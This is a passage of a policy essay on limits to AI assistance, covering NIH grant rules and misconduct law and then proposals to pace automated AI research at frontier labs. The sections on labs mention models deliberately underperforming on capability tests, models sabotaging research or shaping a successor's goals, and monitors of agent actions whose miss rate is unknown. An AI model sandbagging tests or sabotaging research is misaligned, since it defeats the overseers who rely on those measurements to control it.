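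AI may not have caused the difference at NIH. Researchers might, for example, have spent more time on their most promising proposals and also used AI more to polish them. But if AI did help, applicants who follow the rule give up an advantage that their competitors may keep. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, studied a much larger set of 221,425 grant abstracts from NIH, NSF and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). All of these grants were funded, so the abstracts can't show whether AI improved an applicant's chances of funding.

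### The six-application cap

The cap is a countable limit, where an institution caps something easy to count instead of limiting AI help itself. arXiv's limit of two submissions a month is another example, and some proposals for AI labs would cap computing power.

NIH introduced its cap in response to investigators who had submitted more than 40 applications in one round, but it didn't publish its evidence or say how many investigators had done this. Such cases must have been unusual, because only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in all of 2024. NIH's main worry was that a few people could overload its reviewers.

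The counting rules are much more precise than the AI rule. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) summarises NIH's answers to common questions:

- New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count, but training grants, conference grants and a few other types don't.
- An application counts once it passes an administrative check, even if the applicant withdraws it after peer review.
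- The year depends on when the advisory council, which considers applications after peer review, is due to meet.
- If several people lead a project jointly, the application counts against each of them. It doesn't count against co-investigators or mentors.

An administrator can look up all of these facts. The University of Washington (2025) gives its researchers a tracker that lists each person's NIH applications for the year. The university recommends "limited use" of AI and refers researchers to their department's guidance.

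The cap is easy to enforce because it doesn't depend on how applications are written. A seventh application breaks the rule even if the researcher wrote all seven without AI, and the cap alone doesn't stop anyone from having AI write the six that are allowed. It does limit the damage from automation, since someone who might have submitted 40 applications can now submit only six.

The limit also hurts some people who never used AI. Resubmissions count, so a researcher who submits three new applications and has to revise and resubmit all three has used up the year's allowance. Jointly led applications count against each leader's allowance too, so UC Davis advises investigators near the limit to choose each project's leaders carefully. A statistician who helps run many projects might have to accept a lesser title on some of them. The work could still go ahead, but the application would describe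 the statistician's role less accurately. One critic quoted in *Science* predicted that the policy would "squash collaborations like bugs", according to *NIH’s New Rules Try to Curb Tech Abuses*, a Minding the Campus opinion piece that mocks such complaints.

A fixed cap also hurts more when funding is scarce. Overall success rates fell from about 20% in recent years to about 13% in the 2025 financial year, according to DrugMonkey (2026), in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, a biomedical researcher's blog. Suppose that each application succeeds independently at the average rate. The chance of winning at least one grant with six applications would be:

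at 20%: 1 − 0.80^6 ≈ 74%

at 13%: 1 − 0.87^6 ≈ 57%

At the lower rate, a researcher would need eight applications to have about a two-in-three chance, and the cap doesn't allow that many. These figures are rough because applications differ in quality.

### Applications rose anyway

NIH reviewed a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 council meetings, with its cap on applications in effect. By September, with the cap still in effect and the deadlines for small-business grants yet to come, it had more than 35,000 under review for January 2027, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026).

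But a cap that affects so few people could not have reduced the total by much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 987 out of 1,000 applicants submit two applications each and the other 13 submit ten each. That makes 2,104 applications, and the cap would remove 52 of them, or 2.5%. If the 987 submitted 3% more, they would cancel out the reduction.

Applicants had good reasons to submit more. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) found that the number of awards fell in the 2025 financial year and again in 2026. DrugMonkey expected researchers to resubmit many well-reviewed but unfunded proposals. AI may also have made applications quicker to write, but the totals don't show how much each of these causes contributed. They also don't show that the cap failed, because it may have stopped a few people from submitting dozens of applications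 each.

NIH reviewers are still overloaded. The trouble began in the autumn of 2025, when a government shutdown forced NIH to cancel more than 370 meetings that were due to review over 24,000 applications (Reed, 2025, *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review*). NIH then had its panels discuss fewer applications. It is keeping that arrangement for January 2027 because of record application numbers, and most panels will discuss 30% to 35% of applications instead of the usual half. The cap on applications may have prevented some abuse, but it didn't restore normal peer review.

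NIH has also considered a numerical limit on how much research project funding one person can hold at once. It responded to comments on the proposal in *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026).

### What a misconduct finding requires

ORI can't treat every breach of NIH's AI rule as misconduct, because the federal definition covers only fabrication (making up data or results), falsification (manipulating research or leaving out data so that the record is inaccurate) and plagiarism (taking another person's ideas or words without credit). All three can occur in "proposing" research, as North Memorial Health's *Research Misconduct Policy* (2026) notes, so the definition covers grant applications.

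ORI published guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026. According to Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, a consultancy's analysis, the guidance leaves the legal test unchanged. A finding still requires three things besides one of these offences:

- The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
- The person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
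- A preponderance of the evidence supports the finding, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

The institution or the US health department has to prove misconduct, and an honest mistake doesn't qualify. This matters because AI could increase unintentional fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, as Spector-Bagdady warns in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*.

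*Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, a client alert on the revised federal rules, quotes a 2018 decision under which a lead investigator can be liable for "recklessly" letting false material into an application. A professor who signs an AI-written application without reading it could therefore be responsible for the invented data in it. Blaming the software wouldn't help with NSF, whose definition explicitly covers misconduct committed with AI tools.

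### Does undeclared AI drafting count?

Suppose Hana has an LLM write the research plan for an NIH application from her own notes. She checks it carefully and doesn't mention the LLM. Her preliminary data and references are real.

Hana has probably broken NIH's AI rule, but she hasn't fabricated or falsified anything. Plagiarism is also a poor fit because an LLM isn't another person, though it would fit if the LLM had reproduced someone else's ideas or wording and Hana hadn't credited them. In May 2026, NIH and ORI warned that "copying substantial portions of text" with AI tools without disclosing it could be plagiarism, but they didn't explain whether newly generated text counts as copied.

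The revised rules make it harder to read plagiarism broadly. The University of Maine's *Updated Policy and Procedures for Responding to Allegations of Research Misconduct* (2026) states that institutions funded by US health agencies had to adopt the rules by January 2026, and that the new definition of plagiarism excludes self-plagiarism. Ankura explains that the definition also excludes disputes about authorship and credit.

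NIH's rule could still count against Hana. Funders' policies help to establish what a research community accepts, so breaking the rule might show that she departed from accepted practice. But a misconduct finding also requires that she committed one of the three offences. ORI would probably have no case against her, though NIH could take away her funding without a misconduct finding.

It is less clear whether invented references count as research misconduct, and the official advice has changed. In May, NIH and ORI said that presenting non-existent references as real "could constitute data fabrication". The August guidance is narrower, according to Ankura. References usually aren't data or results, so inventing them may fall outside the definition, except in work such as a literature review, where the references can be the data. An author could therefore get a one-year ban from arXiv for inventing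 references even when doing so isn't research misconduct under federal rules.

Disclosing her use of the LLM would have helped Hana somewhat. ORI encourages disclosure, which can help someone defend against certain allegations but doesn't rule out a finding of misconduct.

Misconduct is also hard to prove. ORI expects institutions to prove it with more than a detector's result, even though the standard of proof is only "more likely than not". A detector's flag can be correct without showing misconduct, because it identifies AI wording, which isn't one of the three offences. In the earlier example where 200 out of 969 authors broke a conference's rule, about 93% of the detector's flags were correct, but an investigating committee would still have to establish whether the researchers did the work as they reported it.

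An institution investigating alleged misconduct may need prompts, chat histories and intermediate files. Ankura points out that these may be on personal devices or on servers run by outside companies, and may be hard to recover by the time someone makes an allegation. ORI's guidance doesn't specify which AI records institutions should keep.

### Few findings, and apparently none about AI

ORI received 446 allegations in 2025, according to ORI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It closed 127 cases after an investigation by the researcher's institution, with these results:

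| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| ORI made a finding of misconduct | 2 |
| Institution and ORI found no misconduct | 43 |
| Institution found misconduct, but ORI declined to pursue it | 82 |

The two findings understate how often people face consequences, since institutions can impose their own penalties in the 82 other cases where they found misconduct. ORI's totals have been low before, with three findings in 2021 and seven in 2016, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*.

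None of ORI's published findings appears to involve AI. *U.S. ORI's first finding of 2026* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes the case of a former cancer researcher at the University of Oklahoma who falsified data in two grant applications. For three years, he may take part in federally funded research only under supervision. But ORI opens a case only after an institution has finished its own investigation, so any cases arising from NIH's 2025 rule may not have reached ORI yet.

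### Funders in Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission relies on non-binding guidelines, which it presents as an application of existing principles. The fourth edition of its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) came out in October. Under the guidelines, researchers should consider whether AI is the right tool, remain accountable for the results, protect confidential material and be open about their use of AI.

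The Commission is also more open than NIH to substantive AI assistance. It suggests that AI could become a "fundamental partner or tool in the research process", and mentions mathematical problems that AI recently solved or helped to solve. An NIH applicant who credited AI with part of the research plan might be admitting to a breach of NIH's rules.

The Commission earlier advised funders to allow responsible AI use and ask applicants how they had used it, according to BABL AI's *European Commission Releases Guidelines for Responsible Use of Generative AI in Research*. A later update put more emphasis on checking results, including cited sources, factual claims and summaries, as Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines* explains. Funders that follow this approach don't need to define "substantially developed", but they depend on applicants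 to be honest.

In its 2024 policy, UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, allowed applicants to use generative AI with caution and held them responsible for what they submitted. It did not allow reviewers to use generative AI to assess applications. China's science ministry, which oversees the National Natural Science Foundation, told applicants in its 2023 guidelines on research conduct not to have generative AI produce application materials directly. Like ICML's 2023 rule for papers, this restricts AI-written text, so it seems to leave room for AI-suggested ideas.

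Funders can be stricter with reviewers because of confidentiality. NIH's ban on AI in peer review has no qualifier like "substantially". According to SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy, NIH officials have warned that a breach of confidentiality could lead to dismissal as a reviewer, a government-wide ban from federal funding, or criminal or civil action.

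## Limits on AI assistance used or proposed in AI labs

Funders such as NIH are trying to stop AI from substantially developing grant applications, but in frontier labs, AI already does much of the work of developing AI. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on a securities filing. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

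Claude's share of code counts everything Claude typed, including code for experiments that an engineer thought of. Lines of code also exaggerate how much faster the work is going. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

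Anthropic also tried to measure who was making the decisions. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how far AI has automated the company's research and development. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February.

박정환 (2026) reports in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary in Korean, that the index assigns work to levels. At level 3 Claude collaborates with people, at level 4 it leads, and at level 5 it works entirely on its own. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The scale draws on a list in which the research group Epoch AI rated over sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates them.

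The 26% covers work where Claude took the lead under human supervision, so it doesn't mean that people did the other 74% by themselves. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes leading as making "more consequential decisions", such as which direction to take the research.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. This is probably the only affordable way to rate so much work, but it can be hard for a model to tell whether Claude collaborated or led. Suppose an engineer tells Claude to find out why a training run keeps failing and suggests looking at the data first. Claude checks the data, finds nothing, tries six other explanations and solves the problem. One judge could reasonably call this collaboration because the engineer set the goal and the starting point, while another could say that Claude led. If a judge model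 consistently favored one of these readings, the 26% could be quite different.

박정환 explains that outsiders could verify the figure only if labs used a common method and a third party or another company's model checked the judge. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with about as much access as its internal risk teams have.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

Frontier labs publish safety frameworks, which set out the AI capabilities they consider dangerous and how they would respond. Several include thresholds for automated AI research. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a generational improvement in models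 to a fifth of what it was in 2024. At that level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one threshold for AI that roughly doubles the pace of progress and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost. Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the October 2024 version of its framework defined as two years of average progress in one year.

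Most of these thresholds depend on how much AI speeds up research or what it could do, not on its share of the work. A lab whose AI wrote every line of code could stay below an acceleration threshold if its research went no faster.

People can find it hard to agree on whether a lab has crossed such a limit. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey about how staff used its model. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns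 as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

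That may depend on what the threshold counts. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times its earlier level

Anthropic would then have reached a threshold of two if all acceleration counts, but not if only AI's part does. METR's estimate of the total ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

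### Who reviews the code?

Engineers who no longer write much code can still direct the AI and review its output. Like authors who answer for a whole paper, they may be responsible for more than they have time to check. If reviewing a day's code took an engineer half an hour in 2024, reviewing eight times as much would take four hours. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with Claude.

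Anthropic has therefore automated part of the review. Claude checks every proposed change to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before the change can go in. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. Good human engineers had missed those bugs, so the automated review is useful, but it also means that an AI often checks code that an AI wrote.

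AI also does most of the monitoring of Claude's actions. In August, about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were working at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. 박정환 reports that monitors covered all the agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, while people reviewed about 50 cases a week. These figures don't show how much bad behaviour the monitors missed. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish how often the monitors catch known examples, and let outsiders try to get past them.

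### Anthropic's rules for job applicants

In early 2025, Anthropic asked job applicants not to use AI assistants in their applications, although it encouraged employees to use them at work. It wanted to learn about applicants' interest in the company directly, and to judge how well they communicated without AI help.

In July 2025, Anthropic relaxed this rule to let applicants use Claude to refine a CV or cover letter after writing the first draft themselves. The Columbia research group similarly requires its papers to start with a human draft. Applicants still couldn't use AI in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic said otherwise.

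Anthropic did allow AI on one take-home test for job applicants, and had to keep redesigning it. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), by Anthropic engineer Tristan Hume, describes the test, in which applicants made a program run faster on a simulated chip. Claude Opus 4 beat most applicants within the time limit, and Claude Opus 4.5 later matched the best of them. Some colleagues suggested banning AI, but Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because applicants would use AI in the job. He replaced the realistic problem with unusual puzzles that were harder for Claude. This is a structural change in Corbin's sense, though it works only until a new model can solve the puzzles.

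### The 2024 red line

Labs can revise their own rules whenever they like, so some people want limits set from outside. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing on red lines for AI. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The red line also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

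The red line requires people to take part but sets no minimum for how much they must do. Claude's 26% probably doesn't cross it, because people supervise the work and none of it was at level 5. But if an AI designed its successor and a tired manager clicked "approve" on each of 100 steps, the manager would have explicitly approved everything and arguably assisted. The manager's role would be like that of the human author whom ICLR would still require for a paper written entirely by an LLM.

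Because the red line uses the word "able", it may forbid building a system that could improve itself unaided, even if nobody ever lets it do so. A lab would then need to know what its models can do as well as what they have done.

### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter set no limit and did not call for an immediate slowdown. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had already argued that the world should be able to slow or pause frontier development so that society and safety research can keep up. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown.

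The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, examined three claims behind the letter: that labs are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to pace it is a good response. IFP found some evidence for rapid automation but thought its effects were much less certain. As of August, Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a recent acceleration in AI capabilities, but Epoch AI's independent tests did not. METR's later estimate supports Anthropic's view, partly because METR could include unreleased models.

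"Pacing" could mean almost anything from publishing statistics to a total ban, so IFP proposes an if-then version:

1. Specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them.
2. If a lab exceeds a threshold, give it incentives to move people and computing power out of those activities. They could go towards spreading existing AI more widely, or towards research that makes further automation safer.

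People who disagree about the future could accept the same threshold, because someone who thinks AI research will never accelerate dangerously should expect it to make no difference. The release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, brought a big jump in AI's cybersecurity capabilities. IFP points out that pacing could prevent such jumps from happening every day while still allowing much faster progress than today.

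However, the if-then version postpones the most difficult decision. IFP doesn't set the thresholds, and it asks which activities they should cover but doesn't answer. Its 23 recommendations are preparatory, and none of them limits AI assistance. They include public reporting by labs, more money for the government's AI testing centre and better technology for verifying how labs use their chips.

### Floors on computing power

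The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, was more specific. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) described four options, presented as tentative after about a week's work.

The simplest limit is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. For example, the government could require labs to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. Labs couldn't train new frontier models, though people could still find ways to run the existing ones more efficiently.

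The next option would let development continue with a small share of a lab's computing power. Labs would have to use a minimum share, perhaps 70%, to serve outside customers and another, perhaps 25%, for safety research that they publish. A lab with 100,000 AI chips would then have at most 5,000 for everything else, including training new models, running experiments and having AI agents do research.

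This limit can be measured. It would restrict AI's contribution indirectly, because a lab with few chips left for development can't run many agents or test many of their ideas. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used 6% of its computing power for AI research and development on safety research. The proposed 25% is a share of all computing power, so safety research would need at least four times as much as it got that week.

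Labs could try to get around the floor for customers by having an outside company generate training data and sell it back to them. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Auditors with extensive access to the labs would check compliance with these rules and the use of computing power.

### Publishing safety research instead of defining it

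The floor for safety research seems to require a definition of safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to define, because labs know more about their work than the regulator does and most research probably improves both safety and capabilities. For example, teaching a model to notice its own mistakes makes it safer because it hides fewer errors, and more capable because it gets more answers right. A lab could make a good case for counting this research towards its 25%, and so could a regulator for excluding it.

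The AI Futures Project would avoid the argument by requiring labs to publish all the code and results from that 25%, with limited exceptions. A lab could still use those chips to improve its models' capabilities, but it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the results for free. Labs would therefore have little reason to disguise capability research as safety research, and auditors would mainly check that labs had published their work.

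But if labs had to publish everything, they might keep their best code and methods out of their safety experiments so that rivals couldn't copy them. They could then learn less from the research about the models they actually use. The AI Futures Project would let labs withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and ask auditors to approve further exceptions. Auditors would have to ensure that labs still published any progress on capabilities, so they would need to recognise it. They would therefore be doing some of the sorting that publication was supposed to avoid, though only in disputed cases.

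Publication also doesn't stop capability research from speeding up the whole industry. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as 5% more computing power would. It suggests starting with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if labs used all of it for capabilities, and raising it once the exceptions work well.

### Only models at least nine months old

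The third option would limit AI assistance directly by allowing labs to conduct or assist AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government choose either this rule or the floors on computing power, though the government could combine the rule with the floor for published safety research.

The rule would matter most when progress is fast. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, up from an earlier trend of every seven months. A model from nine months ago would therefore manage tasks shorter by a factor of:

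at a four-month doubling time: 2^(9/4) ≈ 4.8

at a seven-month doubling time: 2^(9/7) ≈ 2.4

If the newest model could do tasks that take a person 48 hours, researchers would have to use one that could do tasks of about 10 hours at the faster rate, or 20 at the slower one. People who don't expect AI to speed up its own development might accept the rule because they would expect to lose little by it.

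It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. And the public would probably get new models before labs used them for research, which would give society more time to react.

A model's age is easy to measure, but "conduct or assist" sets a limit based on what the model contributes. Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. A new model that designed an experiment would clearly break the rule. It is less clear whether correcting the grammar in a research memo or fixing the meeting-room booking software would break it. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these decisions. It would like exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

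### Caps on risk and on pretraining loss

The AI Futures Project's preferred option, if the government could run it well, is a cap on risk. Outside assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe, and the government would require the company to stay below a threshold. The example threshold is an existential risk of roughly 1% per month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, this adds up to:

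1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

This is very high, but the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure for unrestricted development is 75%. Labs could use AI as much as they liked if assessors believed it was safe, so the limit would depend almost entirely on the assessors' judgement.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits that would be easier to measure. Labs would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it falls as models improve. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss curve but arguing that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement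 learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a lab could build a much better AI researcher while keeping the loss constant.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, proposes much stricter limits. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would cap the computation used to train a model at 10^24 operations and require monitoring of large collections of AI chips.

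The draft also prohibits some research, because the cap alone wouldn't be enough. A training method that is ten times as efficient gets as much from 10^24 operations as older methods get from 10^25. The treaty would therefore restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify.

Unlike the nine-month rule, this ban applies whether people or AI do the research, so nobody has to measure AI's contribution. But officials would have to decide which research is dangerous, and someone who only wanted to reduce a hospital's electricity bill might develop a method for training models more cheaply.

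### What each limit depends on

Academic rules define acceptable help by its amount, by the task or by whether a person takes responsibility. Some institutions avoid defining it and count something else instead. The limits for labs can be sorted the same way.

| Limit | Depends on | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for acceleration | Amount, measured by AI's effect on the pace of research | AI writing all the code, if research got no faster |
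| Anthropic's 2025 rules for applicants | Task | Claude polishing a cover letter that the applicant drafted |
| Human review of code | Responsibility | AI writing everything that a person approves |
| The 2024 red line | Responsibility | AI designing its successor with human approval and assistance |
| IFP's if-then plan | Task and amount, with thresholds still to come | Any automation below the thresholds |
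| Floors of 70% and 25% | Countable (computing power) | Complete automation of whatever fits in the other 5% |
| Nine-month rule | Countable (a model's age) and task | Unlimited help from older models |
| Cap on risk | Responsibility, as outside assessors judge it | Any AI use that the assessors consider safe enough |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Countable (a test result) | Complete automation by models within the limit |
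| MIRI's treaty | Task and countable (computing power) | AI help with unrestricted research |

None of the limits in the table caps AI's share of the work, the way Chinese universities do for theses. Such a cap would probably make little sense in a lab where AI already writes over 90% of the code. A cap on the share of work that AI leads would be closer to what worries people, but it would make Anthropic's published figure of 26% a legal test, and the company's own models produce the ratings behind that figure.

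### The case against limits

Some people doubt that AI assistance in labs is special enough to limit. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, notes that some observers expect it to lead to rapid acceleration and less human control, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The report defines AI research automation as any use of AI that accelerates progress, which could include autocomplete. A limit based on this definition would restrict a lot of ordinary programming.

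Limits could also have serious drawbacks. IFP warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. The floor for customers would partly make up for this by giving existing models more computing power to serve the public, but those models couldn't solve problems that require a better one.

Such limits might also slow safety research. Anthropic gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Even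 so, a rule that kept the newest models out of all AI research would sometimes slow work on making them safe.

Foreign competition is a stronger objection to limits that apply only in the United States. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China by about four to eight months. If that was right, a nine-month rule could leave American researchers with weaker AI assistants than Chinese researchers, although American labs would still have far more computing power.

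The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies would slow down too if American companies did, because much of their progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, and the United States could speed up again before then. It also points out that American labs can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so racing ahead might only give China better models to steal. These are reasonable arguments for a short slowdown, but not for a domestic limit that lasts for years. For a limit that long, the AI Futures Project would prefer an international agreement.

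Governments could also misuse the power to limit labs. A cap on risk is especially easy to misuse because it relies on assessors' opinions, and a company that had annoyed the government would struggle to prove that a bad assessment was biased. The AI Futures Project thinks limits on computing power are safer because they apply to every company equally and make violations easier to prove. But the same 70% floor would be easy for a lab with a popular chatbot to meet, while a lab with few customers might have to leave most of its chips idle.

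## Does the academic record carry over to AI labs?

Somebody would have to enforce these limits on labs, and academic institutions have struggled to enforce theirs. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. Academic institutions seldom enforced rules on the amount or kind of AI help unless they tied the rules to something observable.
2. Limits in AI labs would also depend on the amount or kind of AI help.
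3. The people enforcing them would have no better evidence than editors and conference organisers had.
4. Such limits would therefore go largely unenforced.

This argument is a reconstruction rather than any one critic's, though parts of it have appeared in print. Corbin and colleagues described an "enforcement illusion" in universities, and the AI Futures Project worries about limits on labs that depend on an assessor's opinion.

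### Did academic rules really go unenforced?

The academic record mostly carries over to AI labs. ICML flagged nearly 1,000 reviews under its permissive policy but took no action, because it couldn't tell from a flag whether a reviewer had used AI to polish the writing or had delegated judgement to it. There also appears to be no public case of NIH refusing an application under its AI clause.

NeurIPS is the main exception. It required people to write their position papers "substantially" themselves, and the chairs rejected 178 papers. The sceptic could reply that the chairs really enforced a detector score, which is observable, but an institution can find an observable substitute for almost any vague rule if it accepts some mistakes. Limits on the amount of AI help are therefore enforceable in principle, if somebody chooses the substitute and takes responsibility for its errors.

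Weak enforcement can also do some good. ICML probably caught fewer than one in five of the reviewers who broke its ban, yet the ban seems to have reduced LLM use. A limit on labs might need a better catch rate, since one lab that secretly automated its research could do far more harm than some lazy reviewers. On the other hand, the lab would have to break the rule again and again. Suppose that inspectors had only a 1% chance of noticing each breach. Their chance of noticing at least one of 500 breaches would be:

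1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

This assumes that the chances are independent, which overstates how likely inspectors are to detect a breach. A lab that found a way to hide one breach could probably hide the rest the same way.

### Limits that count something else

Some proposals for labs depend only partly, or not at all, on the amount or kind of AI help. The nine-month rule relies mainly on a model's age, and the AI Futures Project's floors and MIRI's treaty rely on computing power. NIH's cap on applications is an academic equivalent.

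Counting also makes corruption easier to catch. The AI Futures Project imagines a company bribing the government to ignore its use of chips for forbidden work. An investigator could later compare the company's chip use with what the rule allowed, but couldn't check an assessor's opinion this way.

Countable limits still require some judgement, such as deciding what counts as AI research under the nine-month rule. At the extreme, the government could ban the use of AI in AI research. Any proven use would then be a violation, as it is under ICML's total ban on LLMs in reviewing, but auditors would still need to know which work the ban covered.

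Limits based on a model's abilities have a different weakness. The AI Futures Project would use capability tests to adjust limits on computing power, which would give labs a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on research tasks to see what it can really do, and by having AI auditors search the lab's research for signs of this.

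### What a lab could know about its own AI use

Editors usually see only the finished paper. But a frontier lab runs the models its staff use, so it can record every request, the model that answered it, the files the model changed and the experiments it started. To catch someone like Elif, who took her objection from a chatbot, a journal would have to see her private conversation with it. If she worked at a lab and used its model, the lab could already have a record of that conversation.

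Lab employees could avoid the logs by using a different LLM, as reviewers could if a conference provided an LLM that logged their use. But the employees would have to give confidential code to a competitor's product, which labs already have strong reasons to prevent.

There are also very few frontier labs. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four companies, whereas NIH had more than 35,000 applications under review in September. METR could spend 11 weeks examining Anthropic, which no conference could do for each submission.

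Logs would have gaps. If an engineer reads a model's suggestion on Monday and presents it as her own in a meeting on Thursday, someone would have to compare the two to notice. A lab may also have tens of thousands of agents working at once, so people could read only a tiny fraction of the logs, and AI would have to do most of the reading. The AI Futures Project sees an advantage in this, because auditors could wipe an AI's memory after it had inspected a company's secrets. But a government that limited AI's role in research because it didn't trust AI might not want to rely on AI to enforce the limit.

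Even so, the weakest part of the sceptic's argument is the claim that enforcers would have no better evidence. Much better evidence could exist, but enforcers would have difficulty getting it.

### When the lab controls the records

Companies currently decide what outside evaluators see. A METR employee describes on the blog Planned Obsolescence how this worked for the Frontier Risk Report. METR had to explain in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk of misaligned AI. It could ask about specific concerns, but not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff vetted the answers, and companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss everything.

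A friend of the METR employee compared this to auditing a building's security without its blueprints, by asking questions like "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" An inspector with so little access would struggle to enforce even a precise limit, because a lab could omit a whole project from its answers.

A lab may also gain from breaking the limit. Conference organisers get nothing when a reviewer secretly uses an LLM, but a lab that secretly uses its best model for research could get ahead of its competitors. Universities have a milder conflict of interest when they investigate their own researchers, yet they had found misconduct in most of the cases that ORI closed in 2025. But those universities were mostly judging individuals, and didn't have to give up the main thing they were competing over.

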